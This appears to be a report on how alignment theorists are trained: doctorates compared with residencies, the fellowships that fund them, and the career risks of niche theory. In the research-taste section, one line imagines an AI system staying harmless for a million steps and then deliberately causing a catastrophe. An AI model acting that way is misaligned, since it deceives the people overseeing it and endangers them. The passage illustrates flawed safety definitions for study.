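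None of the programs described here appears to have published a comparison with rejected applicants. MATS could start by comparing the applicants it admitted with those on its waiting list, who nearly got in, and looking up what both groups are doing 18 months later. Public career pages would provide much of this information, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. The admitted applicants would still have been slightly stronger on average, and anyone later admitted from the waiting list would have to count as a participant.

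One cohort of theorists would be too small for a reliable comparison. With 36 people in one group and 39 in the other, and about 70% of each working in alignment, chance could produce a difference of 20 percentage points. Four cohorts would reduce that difference to about 10 points. MATS now runs three programs a year, so it could collect the names for four cohorts in little more than a year, but would then have to wait for their careers to develop.

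## Can a residency replace a doctorate in mathematics-heavy alignment research?

A residency can turn a trained mathematician into an alignment researcher, but there is little evidence that it can teach someone to be a mathematician. A PhD in mathematics provides technical knowledge, research taste and a credential, and a few months with a mentor might make up for the lack of one of these but not the others. The published arguments rarely consider the three separately. They also mostly concern AI safety as a whole, where the usual project is a machine-learning experiment, and some are weaker when applied to people who prove theorems.

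### The case for a doctorate

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is the fullest defence of doctorates. It mainly reflects the opinions of Adam Gleave, who took a PhD at Berkeley and founded the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI. He is writing for aspiring "research leads", who come up with research ideas, choose the best and decide how to respond to the results. He thinks a PhD is not the best preparation for most other jobs in the field.

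Gleave mainly argues that a mentor lets beginners find out more often whether their ideas are any good. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often recognise a dead end straight away. A student who brings a new idea to every weekly meeting gets about 250 verdicts in five years, compared with ten for someone who learns only by finishing projects. The student also hears the reasons, and can learn to predict how other professors, postdocs and senior students would judge the same idea. A mentor's opinion is worth less than a real result because the mentor may be wrong.

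A doctorate also comes with three to five years of fairly secure funding, which Gleave considers long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. Advisors have a reason to help, since other academics judge them partly by how their students do.

He compares this with working alone and with taking a research job. Independent researchers usually have no mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Employees generally work on other people's ideas, and he names ARC among the nonprofits that often have a set agenda. He doesn't consider residencies as an alternative, although they provide the mentor that independent researchers lack.

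Gleave concedes that advisors vary in quality, that many students suffer from poor mental health, and that a PhD does very little to teach people to judge whether a result would matter for safety. He still recommends one because he thinks the alternatives are usually worse.

### The case against

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who began a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. The former student thinks most academic papers have no effect on the world. Doctoral students lack the computing power and the access to unreleased models that many experiments need, and they may not know which problems are urgent inside the AI companies. Their projects last months or years, so they wait a long time to learn whether an idea worked. They may get only one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the topic. A PhD also takes three to seven years and tends to make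 people unhappy.

Even so, the former student agrees with Gleave about research taste. Doctoral students can try their own ideas, see them fail and come up with better ones, which they could not do if a boss told them what to work on.

Two objections on online forums are more relevant to theory. One researcher doubted that the structure of a PhD helps students find new approaches to the core problems of alignment. Students who develop taste in order to get published may develop the wrong taste. The researcher suggested that good answers to perhaps five or ten of the 213 research problems on one list might plausibly lead to real progress, and favored creating places with some of a university's advantages and fewer of its drawbacks. The researcher allowed that a PhD could be worthwhile if it gave a student deep expertise and real freedom to explore, but thought this was rare, though more likely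 in mathematics than in machine learning.

The other objection came from a seventh-year PhD student whose thesis was unlikely to help with alignment. The student argued that the first couple of years are useful because they provide a fairly broad technical background, but that later work is so specialised that it helps only with very similar projects. They advised spending the rest of the program on alignment research and continuing to ask whether finishing is worthwhile. Someone who agreed joked that dropping out of a PhD was one of the field's most widely recognised credentials, since it shows technical training and initiative.

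That advice suits American doctorates, which begin with courses. Someone in Britain who wants only the broad background would do better to take a master's degree.

### Which arguments depend on experiments?

Computing power matters much less to theorists. The former student called it a "medium-sized deal" even for AI safety in general, and listed theory among the areas where it is less important. Wu and colleagues tested their estimation algorithm on networks that were tiny by current standards.

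Distance from the AI companies is also less of a handicap for theorists. The former student accepts that fundamental research provides building blocks for later breakthroughs and that companies won't use it immediately. But distance from nonprofits is a similar problem for theorists. A student in a mathematics department may never meet the people at ARC who know which question in its agenda most needs an answer.

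Some arguments for doctorates are also weaker for theoretical research. One defender of PhDs pointed out that even with a mediocre advisor, students learn to compare a new method with a baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. Safety researchers without a PhD or a close mentor often skip these steps, but none of the steps helps with proving a theorem. The nearest equivalent for a theorist is learning to find the gap in a proof, which mathematics departments teach well.

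Slow feedback appears in both cases, and for theorists it probably favours the doctorate. Gleave observes that people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, can test their ideas quickly, so working without a mentor may hold them back only a little. He expects it to hold people back much more in subjects that lack such tests, and theory often lacks them. A theorist can check a proof in days or weeks, but may need years to find out whether the theorem was worth proving. That makes a long apprenticeship more valuable, provided the supervisor can judge the student's ideas. A supervisor who doesn't know the topic is also a bigger problem in theory, because the student can't run an experiment instead.

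### Knowledge

Technical knowledge is the easiest part of a doctorate to get elsewhere, though it takes longer than a residency. A typical American graduate course takes about 117 hours, with three hours of lectures a week for 13 weeks and twice as long spent on homework. The Iliad Intensive takes about 130 hours, roughly the same as one course, and a doctoral student in mathematics might take ten courses. The Intensive relies on students already knowing most of the mathematics.

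People can learn that mathematics without starting a PhD, since a master's degree or textbooks can cover much of it. Gergely, a Stanford mathematics PhD who had worked with Vanessa Kosoy for two years, offered an online course in learning theory for $200, refundable to those who attended. According to *Announcement*, each week was planned to have an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of problems, and applicants had to submit solutions to a set of questions. At four hours a week, a student would need more than six months to spend the 117 hours that a single graduate course takes.

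Doctoral students no longer have to leave university to learn alignment theory. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course with a week on agency and decision theory. Its suggested reading includes the Iliad Intensive's curriculum and lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. Anyone who already knows the mathematics can therefore learn the basics of the field at a university, in a residency or alone.

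### Research taste

Taste is harder to acquire from a course. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute's alignment team announced a nonprofit called Resolution, which hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders include Daniel Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate as an alignment method. In its announcement, Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn this kind of judgement "through long experience and intensive mentorship".

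A small example shows how a bad definition can waste a student's time. Suppose a student wants to prove that an AI system becomes safe as it learns. The student defines this to mean that the probability of a catastrophe at step t goes to zero as t grows. A system for which that probability is 1/t, starting from step 2, satisfies the definition. But if the steps are independent, its chance of reaching step n without a catastrophe is

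(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/n) = 1/n,

which is only 0.1% after a thousand steps and keeps falling towards zero. If the probability at each step is 1/t² instead, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe never drops below a half. The difference is that the numbers 1/t² add up to a finite total and the numbers 1/t do not, which the student's definition ignores. The student could spend six months proving correct theorems about it. A good supervisor would probably object within minutes, and suggest a limit on the total probability.

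Any competent probability theorist could catch that mistake. Asking whether the steps are independent requires knowledge of alignment, because an AI system waiting for a chance to misbehave might be harmless for a million steps and then deliberately cause a catastrophe. University supervisors are generally better placed to offer the mathematical criticism, and mentors at nonprofits to ask about alignment. This matches Gleave's admission that PhDs do little to teach people which results matter for safety.

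Residency mentors meet with their fellows often, but over a short period. Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week adds up to about 130 hours over a five-year doctorate. A MATS fellow at ARC gets one to three hours a week for 12 weeks, or 12 to 36 hours. A year's extension at an hour a week would bring the total to between 64 and 88 hours.

Readers of Gleave's post argued about whether this is enough. One thought the popularity of programs like MATS showed that mentors were less scarce than he claimed. Another replied that good taste probably takes the several years of mentoring that a PhD provides. A third, who had a PhD in a related field, estimated that learning to develop and evaluate research programs usually takes less than 1% of a doctoral student's time. For a student who works 2,000 hours a year for five years, that could still be almost 100 hours.

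A residency is limited by its length as well as by hours with a mentor. A fellow who chooses a problem in week 2 will rarely know by week 12 whether it was a good choice, because the difficulty that makes an approach fail may take months to appear. A doctoral student makes several such choices over five years and sees how they turn out. A residency can still do a lot for people who already have good taste in mathematics and need to learn which mathematical questions matter for alignment.

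### How many theorists have doctorates?

Public biographies give some idea of how current researchers in this area trained. The count below covers 12 researchers connected to four groups: ARC, Timaeus, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL, and Simplex, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems represent information. It includes all five full-time researchers ARC lists, but at the other groups it includes only people whose education or academic career is public. It also includes outside researchers who collaborate closely with a group or receive its funding.

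A person counts as having a doctorate if a biography mentions one, or if they have held a job that normally requires one, such as a postdoc or a tenured post in mathematics. Current doctoral students count as not having one. The Timaeus row describes the group before its founders set up Resolution.

| Group | Doctorate (field) | No doctorate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Paul Christiano (statistical learning theory), Jacob Hilton (set theory), Mike Winer (physics) | None known | Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu |
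| Timaeus | Daniel Murfet (pure mathematics) | Jesse Hoogland, Liam Carroll | None |
| Simplex | Adam Shai (neuroscience), Paul Riechers (theoretical physics) | None known | None |
| Kosoy's group | Gergely (mathematics) | Vanessa Kosoy | None |

Seven of the 12 have doctorates, three do not, and the status of the other two is unknown, so the share is between 58% and 75%. Winer and Murfet are counted as having doctorates because of the jobs they held. Winer was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study when he invited another physicist to visit ARC, according to the visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Murfet gave up a tenured post.

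None of the seven appears to have a doctorate in alignment. Hilton's doctorate was in set theory at Leeds, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, and he later worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. MATS reports that Riechers spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore after his doctorate and that Shai worked in neuroscience for more than a decade.

Christiano's case is similar, though he was already partly involved in the field. He describes his Berkeley PhD as being in statistical learning theory, while Aaronson, in *OpenAI!*, remembers him doing a doctorate in quantum computing and working part-time on AI safety. Aaronson credits him with bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety, including through debate. A doctorate in another subject can therefore provide methods that the researcher may bring to alignment, as well as general training.

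Eric Neyman also trained in another field first. According to MATS's *Eric Neyman*, he was a doctoral student at Columbia before he joined ARC, and worked on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which uses computer science to study how to form and combine beliefs. The count omits him because he isn't on ARC's list of researchers.

The three people without doctorates reached the field in different ways, and Hoogland is the best example here of the residency route. He has a master's degree in theoretical physics, took part in MATS, worked as a research assistant in a university group and co-founded Timaeus. But Timaeus took its research agenda from Murfet, who had spent years as a professional mathematician.

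Carroll wrote his master's thesis under Murfet on how singular learning theory might explain why neural networks generalize to new data. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, he then did independent research on a grant, and Timaeus now helps fund his job. His university supervisor knew his exact subject, but supervised him for less time than a doctorate would have allowed.

Kosoy is still a doctoral student, and her group is very small. Her appeal in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing.

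Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote early work on tiling agents, never went to university. His career is good evidence that a theorist doesn't need a PhD, but he did this work before the current residencies existed, so it isn't evidence for or against them.

We can't conclude from the count that doctorates made the seven people good at alignment theory, since there may be a strong selection effect. Christiano was already an exceptional student as an MIT undergraduate, when his course project became a joint paper with Aaronson on "quantum money", a scheme for using quantum physics to make money impossible to counterfeit. He might have done well in alignment without going to Berkeley.

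The count also excludes people who tried to join these groups and failed. Among the ten people whose status is known, seven have doctorates and three don't. If half of all serious applicants had a doctorate, those with one were 2.3 times as likely to get in as those without. If 70% had one, both kinds of applicant had equal chances, and if 80% did, applicants with doctorates were less likely to get in. None of the four groups seems to have published the share of applicants with doctorates.

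### The credential

Alignment nonprofits rarely require a degree. In an older advertisement for theorists, ARC wanted people with a strong background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, but was open to applicants with no research record. Simplex, in its *Research Scientist* advertisement, asks for people who can do rigorous mathematics and learn from several fields. In *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, from September 2026, Resolution accepts either a PhD or "a record of rigorous research experience".

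Anthropic's fellowship is also open to people without PhDs or published papers, and Anthropic has hired more than 35% of its past fellows. But the fellowship mainly supports experimental research, so theorists shouldn't expect to be hired at the same rate. The former student's most prominent examples of successful researchers without PhDs also do experimental work. They are the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who have no graduate degrees.

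Theorists may find it harder to do without a doctorate when their work is unusual. If someone proves a well-known conjecture, other mathematicians will check the proof no matter who wrote it. A new definition of agency is much harder to assess, and readers may not spend a week on it unless they have some reason to trust its author. A reference from a respected mentor can help, at least among people who know the mentor.

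A residency cannot replace a doctorate for someone who wants to become a professor. This affects alignment theory as a whole, because the field needs professors to supervise its doctoral students.

### Converting mathematicians and training new ones

According to Ogar, the Iliad Fellowship expects doctoral-level experience, and its fellows do research that builds on their existing work. Asked why it was limited to PhD students, Iliad replied that it didn't require the degree but wanted the sort of people who would have one or be working towards one. The program therefore turns trained mathematicians into alignment researchers. If a fellow has spent five years on a doctorate, the 13 weeks in London are less than 5% of the total training.

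Resolution is more explicit about leaving early training to others. It plans to hire experienced researchers and has no current plans to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. The founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for those people, and ask for ideas about how the field could create something like postdoctoral posts for them. The organisation has since set up an agent foundations team that includes Abram Demski. According to Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the plan is to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

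The great advantage of conversion is the number of people available. American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, whereas the universities discussed earlier together probably take on no more than about ten new alignment theory students a year. If one in a hundred of those graduates moved into alignment, the field would gain about 20 people a year. One of Gleave's readers suggested recruiting more people who already have PhDs, which would avoid the five-year wait.

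Recruiting people who already know the mathematics only works while universities keep training mathematicians, and it doesn't help an undergraduate decide what to do next. Several programs admit people without a doctorate, including the Iliad Intensive and Kosoy's mentorship. But Kosoy's applicants must have proved original theorems, and most people prove their first ones in graduate school. Udell and colleagues announced that Iliad would select applicants by their "estimated mathematical strength", which a doctorate tends to increase. These criteria are fair to people who learned mathematics in an unusual way, but the programs still rely on others to provide most of the mathematical training.

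Dovetail comes closer to training beginners. Its 2026 fellowship was open to enthusiastic undergraduates as well as postdocs, but applicants had to live in the UK. The group was to have about four to six people and two leaders, and fellows could get an extension if there was money. If some of the undergraduates were choosing and proving their own theorems two or three years later, without going to graduate school, that would be evidence that a residency can replace a doctorate. Dovetail does not seem to have published any such results.

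People can also do both. In a reply to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, someone from a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for those who don't have one yet, and noted that students can attend fellowships during it. Gleave similarly advises students to spend time at a safety nonprofit or on a company's safety team. For a theorist, the best time to do this is probably after the qualifying examinations, when the student knows enough mathematics to contribute but can still change thesis topic. Three ten-week summer visits to ARC would give the student 30 weeks with people who work on alignment every day, while still leaving them a supervisor to check their proofs.

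## Who pays for doctoral students in alignment?

In the United States, most doctoral students in mathematics and computer science pay no tuition and receive a stipend. The money comes from teaching, the supervisor's research grant or a fellowship, and many students use more than one before they finish.

A teaching assistant marks homework and runs problem classes, commonly for up to 20 hours a week during term. This funding doesn't depend on the thesis topic, but the work leaves less time for the thesis. A research assistant works on a project the supervisor has promised to a funder. This leaves more time for research, but a student working on tiling would need a supervisor with a grant that covers it. Some grants are broader, such as the one that supports theoretical computer science for alignment in Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas.

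A graduate fellowship is money that a funder awards to a particular student. A student with a fellowship costs the supervisor nothing, so a professor in a neighbouring field may agree to a topic that the professor's own grants wouldn't cover. Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, offers *Career development and transition funding*, which is mainly meant for people who can't find enough money elsewhere. But it will also consider graduate students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach.

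Fellows still have to satisfy the funder, because each fellowship has its own definition of eligible research.

### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The best-known fellowship for alignment bears the name of Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, runs it with the Beneficial AI Foundation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows receive:

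- tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension
- a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, the UK and Canada
- a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing
- invitations to events with other researchers in the field

The institute also repaid short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five doctoral programs. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the stipend slightly differently, as whatever the student's program pays, up to $40,000.

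Fellows must work on "AI existential safety", which the institute defines as two kinds of research. The first is research into the most probable ways AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential (an "existential catastrophe"), and into which kinds of research would make this less likely. The second is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

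The second part explicitly includes new formalisms for analysing advanced AI systems, as long as the analysis helps to predict or prevent such catastrophes. Work on tiling should qualify, since it concerns whether an AI system will keep its safety properties when it modifies itself. The institute does not automatically count research that makes AI systems more competent in general, such as creating agents that can pursue objectives in partially observable environments. Many theorems about what an agent can learn are close to that example, so a learning theorist would need to show that the theorem belonged to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

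Fellows also make a pledge about their later employment. They confirm that they know the institute considers it "a net negative for humanity" to move from the fellowship to a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation, even to work on a safety team. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows who take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay each month, including stock options and bonuses, to a charity that both they and the institute accept.

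Someone who earned $400,000 in salary and stock in the first year would therefore give away $200,000, as much as the fellowship's entire five-year stipend. The two-year limit applies to when the job starts, and the wording sets no end date for the donations.

The institute wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest, and people who hope to work for a company may well be slower to criticise it. But the pledge also covers jobs that alignment theorists have often taken. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt both went to DeepMind after their doctorates. The pledge does not cover universities, government institutes or nonprofits such as ARC.

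The fellowship lists 15 winners. Eight are from the class of 2022 and cannot have signed the current version of the pledge, which mentions xAI, because xAI did not exist until 2023.

| University | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Stanford | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cambridge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ETH Zurich | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
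| MIT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oxford | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

The institute lists Zhijing Jin under Toronto, where she is now an assistant professor. The table lists her under ETH Zurich because Open Philanthropy described her in 2022 as a doctoral student there and at the Max Planck Institute in Germany.

Between one and three of the 15 fellows did theory, depending on what counts. A strict standard includes only fellows whose doctorates mainly produced definitions, theorems or formal arguments. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked on safe Pareto improvements at Carnegie Mellon, clearly qualifies. A looser standard also includes anyone whose profile mentioned theoretical work among their interests when they won the award. This adds Johannes Treutlein, who planned to do both empirical and theoretical research, and Erik Jenner, who had worked on a better theoretical understanding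 of reward functions. None of the other 12 seems to be known mainly for theorems. Most of the money has therefore gone to experimental researchers.

The most recent deadline for the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship was 21 November 2025, and its list of fellows does not yet include a class of 2026. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026. It says it is pausing to reassess the program's direction and has no timeline to share. The pause also covers its awards for postdocs and for students of AI governance (Future of Life Institute, *Fellowships*).

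### The Cooperative AI fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also helped fund Vincent Conitzer's lab, supports students who work on cooperation and conflict among AI systems. It chose 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications, or about 6%, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Applications were up 35% from the first round a year earlier.

Several of these fellows do theoretical work. Kiriaki Fragkia, at Carnegie Mellon, combines machine learning theory with game theory. Michelle Si, at Harvard, looks for formal definitions of consensus. Others study how language models collude or help groups of people deliberate.

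Most of the 2026 fellows received budgets for travel, computing and wellbeing but no salary. The exceptions were the "Scholars", the top 1% of applicants (two or three of 240), who could receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* does not pay tuition or a living stipend. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. The award lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it if their research stays on cooperative AI and the foundation has the money. Applications close on 20 December 2026, and students can hold the fellowship alongside other funding.

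The foundation's support is now useful mainly to students who already have an income. The foundation also generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, so a thesis on ARC's estimation problem would not fit, but one like Oesterheld's would fit well.

### Two earlier fellowships

Open Philanthropy ran the largest fellowship of this kind from 2018 to 2022. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised up to five years of support, with a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, for AI and machine learning students who wanted to concentrate on the technology's long-term effects. According to Open Philanthropy, the 2021 class had four fellows from 397 applicants.

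| Class | Fellows | Total award | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The 2022 average is low partly because five of the 11 fellows held the Buterin fellowship as well, and the two funders split their costs equally. Some fellows were also well into their degrees. Adam Gleave, who later wrote the defence of doctorates discussed in the previous section, was in his fifth year.

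Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022. The whole program cost $8.7 million, including $1,245,000 for the first class. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* reports that the technical safety team at Open Philanthropy's successor made more than $150 million in grants in 2025 alone, so lack of money does not explain the fellowship's disappearance.

Coefficient Giving still pays for graduate study, but it now considers applicants one at a time. They can apply at any time with a proposal of up to 250 words, a personal statement and a short budget, and it aims to review applications within six weeks. It has no fixed number of awards. Its published examples include an undergraduate who wants a PhD in machine learning to reduce risks from AI, and it has helped pay for a doctorate in law and AI at Cambridge. This is probably the best remaining specialist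 source for an alignment theorist who needs a full stipend from 2027, but applicants can't use a list of past classes to estimate their chances.

The other program was much shorter-lived. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered graduate students $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The fellowship was part of a $10 million grants program that OpenAI launched with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to use it. It also hoped to continue the fellowship if the first year went well.

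No second year seems to have followed. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which Leike had co-led, in May 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The company's newer Safety Fellowship is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). It supports outside researchers but does not fund a degree. Anthropic's fellowship is also a research placement, and it provides about $15,000 a month for computing, most of which a theorist would not need.

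### The National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a far larger scheme, the Graduate Research Fellowship, which covers the sciences and engineering. It provides a stipend of $37,000 a year for three years. The university receives another $16,000 a year towards the cost of the student's education, according to UT Austin. Fellows can use the award at any accredited American graduate school, so it suits a student who has found a sympathetic supervisor who has no grant. Foreign students without permanent residence can't apply.

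NSF usually awarded about 2,000 Ph.D. fellowships a year. In April 2025 it halved the number to 1,000, after rumours that the Trump administration would ask for a massive cut to its budget. Aaronson wrote at the time that the reduction in awards had almost certainly affected students he knew. Months later NSF added 500 awards, mostly in subjects the administration favoured, such as AI and quantum science. In April 2026 it made a record 2,599 awards, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*.

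The recovery may not last, as *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF expects to make 1,500 awards in 2027. The White House asked for deep cuts to the program two years running, then proposed expanding it in July 2026. Nearly 14,000 people applied in 2026, and about 19% succeeded. If the same number apply for 2027, the success rate will be about 11%.

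AI awards grew less than awards overall during the recovery. NSF classed 103 of the 2026 awards as AI or machine learning, 17% more than the year before, but the total number of awards rose by 73%, so AI's share fell from about 6% to 4%. An alignment theorist could also apply under mathematics or another part of computer science, where reviewers would judge the proposal mainly as a contribution to that field.

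NSF has also stopped accepting applications from second-year graduate students, so a student who discovers alignment during the second year of courses can no longer apply. The current round closed on 20 October 2026 for computer science and 23 October for mathematics.

### Newer sources

No new fellowship comparable to Buterin's seems to have appeared. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) reports that Google's philanthropic arm announced $13 million for its PhD fellowships on 12 November 2026. If all of it went to the 148 new fellows, they would receive an average of about $88,000 each. *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* (Rojas, 2026) adds that they get computing resources and mentorship from Google's researchers. The program covers 11 areas of computing and AI, and an alignment theorist would have to compete as a computer scientist.

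A smaller award, closer to the subject, supports one doctoral student at the University of Virginia in a lab that studies the interpretability and safety of AI systems (UVA School of Data Science, *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*). The company Mace AI is paying for only the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026).

Professors can also pay students from project grants, which students can't apply for alone. The UK AI Security Institute's The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000. A grant of that size could support a student for several years if its terms allowed it. Applications have closed, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

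### How many residencies would a doctorate buy?

The Buterin stipend comes to $200,000 over five years. A fellow in Iliad's September 2026 cohort received about $18,000 for three months, so a donor could pay about eleven Iliad fellows with the same money.

This leaves out tuition. NSF's education allowance of $16,000 a year is a rough estimate of it, or $80,000 over five years, although many universities charge more. With tuition and the $10,000 research fund included, the doctorate costs $290,000, enough for 16 Iliad allowances. Open Philanthropy's average for its 2019 fellows was also almost exactly $290,000.

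It also leaves out what Iliad spends on staff, offices, teaching and finding mentors. The two sums also pay for different amounts of research, since the eleven fellows work for a total of 33 months and the doctoral student works for 60. Even with tuition and the research fund included, the student costs about $4,800 a month, compared with $6,000 for a fellow's allowance alone.

The biggest omission is the cost of doctoral training, which most of Iliad's fellows already have and which a university or government has usually paid for. If that training also cost $290,000, the total for training a mathematician and funding one fellowship is $308,000, of which Iliad's donors pay 6%.

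A donor who only wants more people to work on alignment theory can reasonably ignore money that others have already spent. Suppose paying for a doctorate raises the chance that someone becomes an alignment theorist by 40 percentage points. Sixteen residency fellowships would produce as many theorists if each raised its fellow's chance by 2.5 points. Nobody has measured either effect, but 2.5 points is a low threshold. Residencies therefore look like better value for such a donor, at least while there are enough trained mathematicians to fill them.

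The value of a doctoral fellowship also depends on what the student would have done without it. The Future of Life Institute restricted awards for existing students to those who would otherwise have had no funding for existential safety research. If the department would have paid the student to teach instead, the fellowship gives them more time and a freer choice of subject but doesn't produce an additional PhD.

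### When the money runs out before the degree

Many grants last only three years, about half the length of an American doctorate. A student who starts in autumn 2027 on a new three-year grant will have money until summer 2030. By then, the student may be only a year past the qualifying examinations, with most of the thesis still to write. Two more years at $40,000 a year, plus tuition at NSF's rate, would cost $112,000.

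The student can teach, but 20 hours a week for two 15-week terms is 600 hours a year, so two years of teaching would take about as long as seven months of full-time research. The supervisor may win another grant, but it may be for a different subject. A student of complexity theory could probably adapt, but one working on infra-Bayesianism might have to abandon a half-finished thesis because few funders would pay for the rest of it.

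NSF fellows can spread their three years of support over a five-year period, so they can teach while taking courses and save some of the fellowship for the thesis. Students funded by a supervisor's grant have less control over the timing because they usually have to use the money before the grant expires.

One-year awards are riskier still. A student who needs four renewals to finish a five-year degree, each with a 90% chance of success, has only a 66% chance of getting all four. The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellows now face this uncertainty over their travel and computing budgets, but the student at Virginia may face it over living expenses.

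Students whose outside funding ends may have to leave before finishing the degree unless their department guarantees support, as the Californian programme that Ma and colleagues studied did. With a guarantee, they teach more instead. Applicants should therefore ask for the number of guaranteed years in writing, and whether the guarantee still holds if they change topic or supervisor. A three-year grant is less of a problem in Britain, where it may cover all or most of the doctorate.

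## What career risks does a student of niche alignment theory take?

The main career risk in a niche theory, even for a student with secure funding, is finishing a doctorate that few people can judge. A niche theory is an agenda, such as tiling or infra-Bayesianism, with so few researchers that it has no regular journals, conferences or faculty posts of its own. Debate is much less risky because complexity theorists can assess it.

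### From the first paper to the first job

Peer review is the first risk. Mathematics journals usually ask one or two specialists to check a paper and often take nine months or more to decide. A good analyst can follow a proof about infra-Bayesian regret without knowing the research agenda behind it, but may not see why the theorem matters, and journals reject many correct papers for being uninteresting.

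Computer science conferences usually decide on a paper in about four months, using three or more reviewers who may know little about its topic. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former student, exaggerates when it compares peer review to a random number generator, but when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 882 papers in 2021, they disagreed about 23% of them. In philosophy, a referee may reject a paper because of its premises. A mathematician will usually accept "suppose an agent can rewrite its own code" as an assumption, but a philosopher may want an argument that it is worth supposing.

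Slow publication decisions hurt mathematicians most. A student who submits a first theorem in June 2030 and applies for jobs in November 2031 has 17 months to get it accepted. That is enough time for four conference decisions, but only one from a journal that takes nine months to decide.

There are also few suitable places to publish. Alignment researchers read LessWrong, but a post there counts for little with most hiring committees, and the agent foundations conference is tiny. Some niche work has appeared in other fields' venues. MIRI researchers presented a short version of logical induction at TARK, a conference on reasoning and knowledge for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, and Nate Soares of MIRI published a defence of MIRI's approach to decision theory in the Journal of Philosophy. Pure mathematics is probably the hardest field to publish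 in, because a paper whose main contribution is a new definition may have no theorem deep enough for a mathematics journal.

The student also needs references. American universities commonly ask for at least three letters, and a student of tiling might know only one person who can judge the quality of the work. In mathematics, the most useful letters compare the applicant with other people at the same stage, which is difficult if nobody else at that stage works on the topic. Computer scientists have an advantage because they can ask someone who supervised them during an internship at a company.

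In philosophy, the reputation of the department seems to matter too. Zhao's *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs* uses a 2025 survey to estimate the chance that a philosopher working in a university has a permanent post. The estimate is 82% for graduates of the top 20 departments and 70% for graduates of unranked ones, after adjusting for graduation year, gender and family background. The survey can't show how much of this gap comes from better-known referees. But a student who picks an obscure department for its one sympathetic supervisor may be less likely to get a permanent post.

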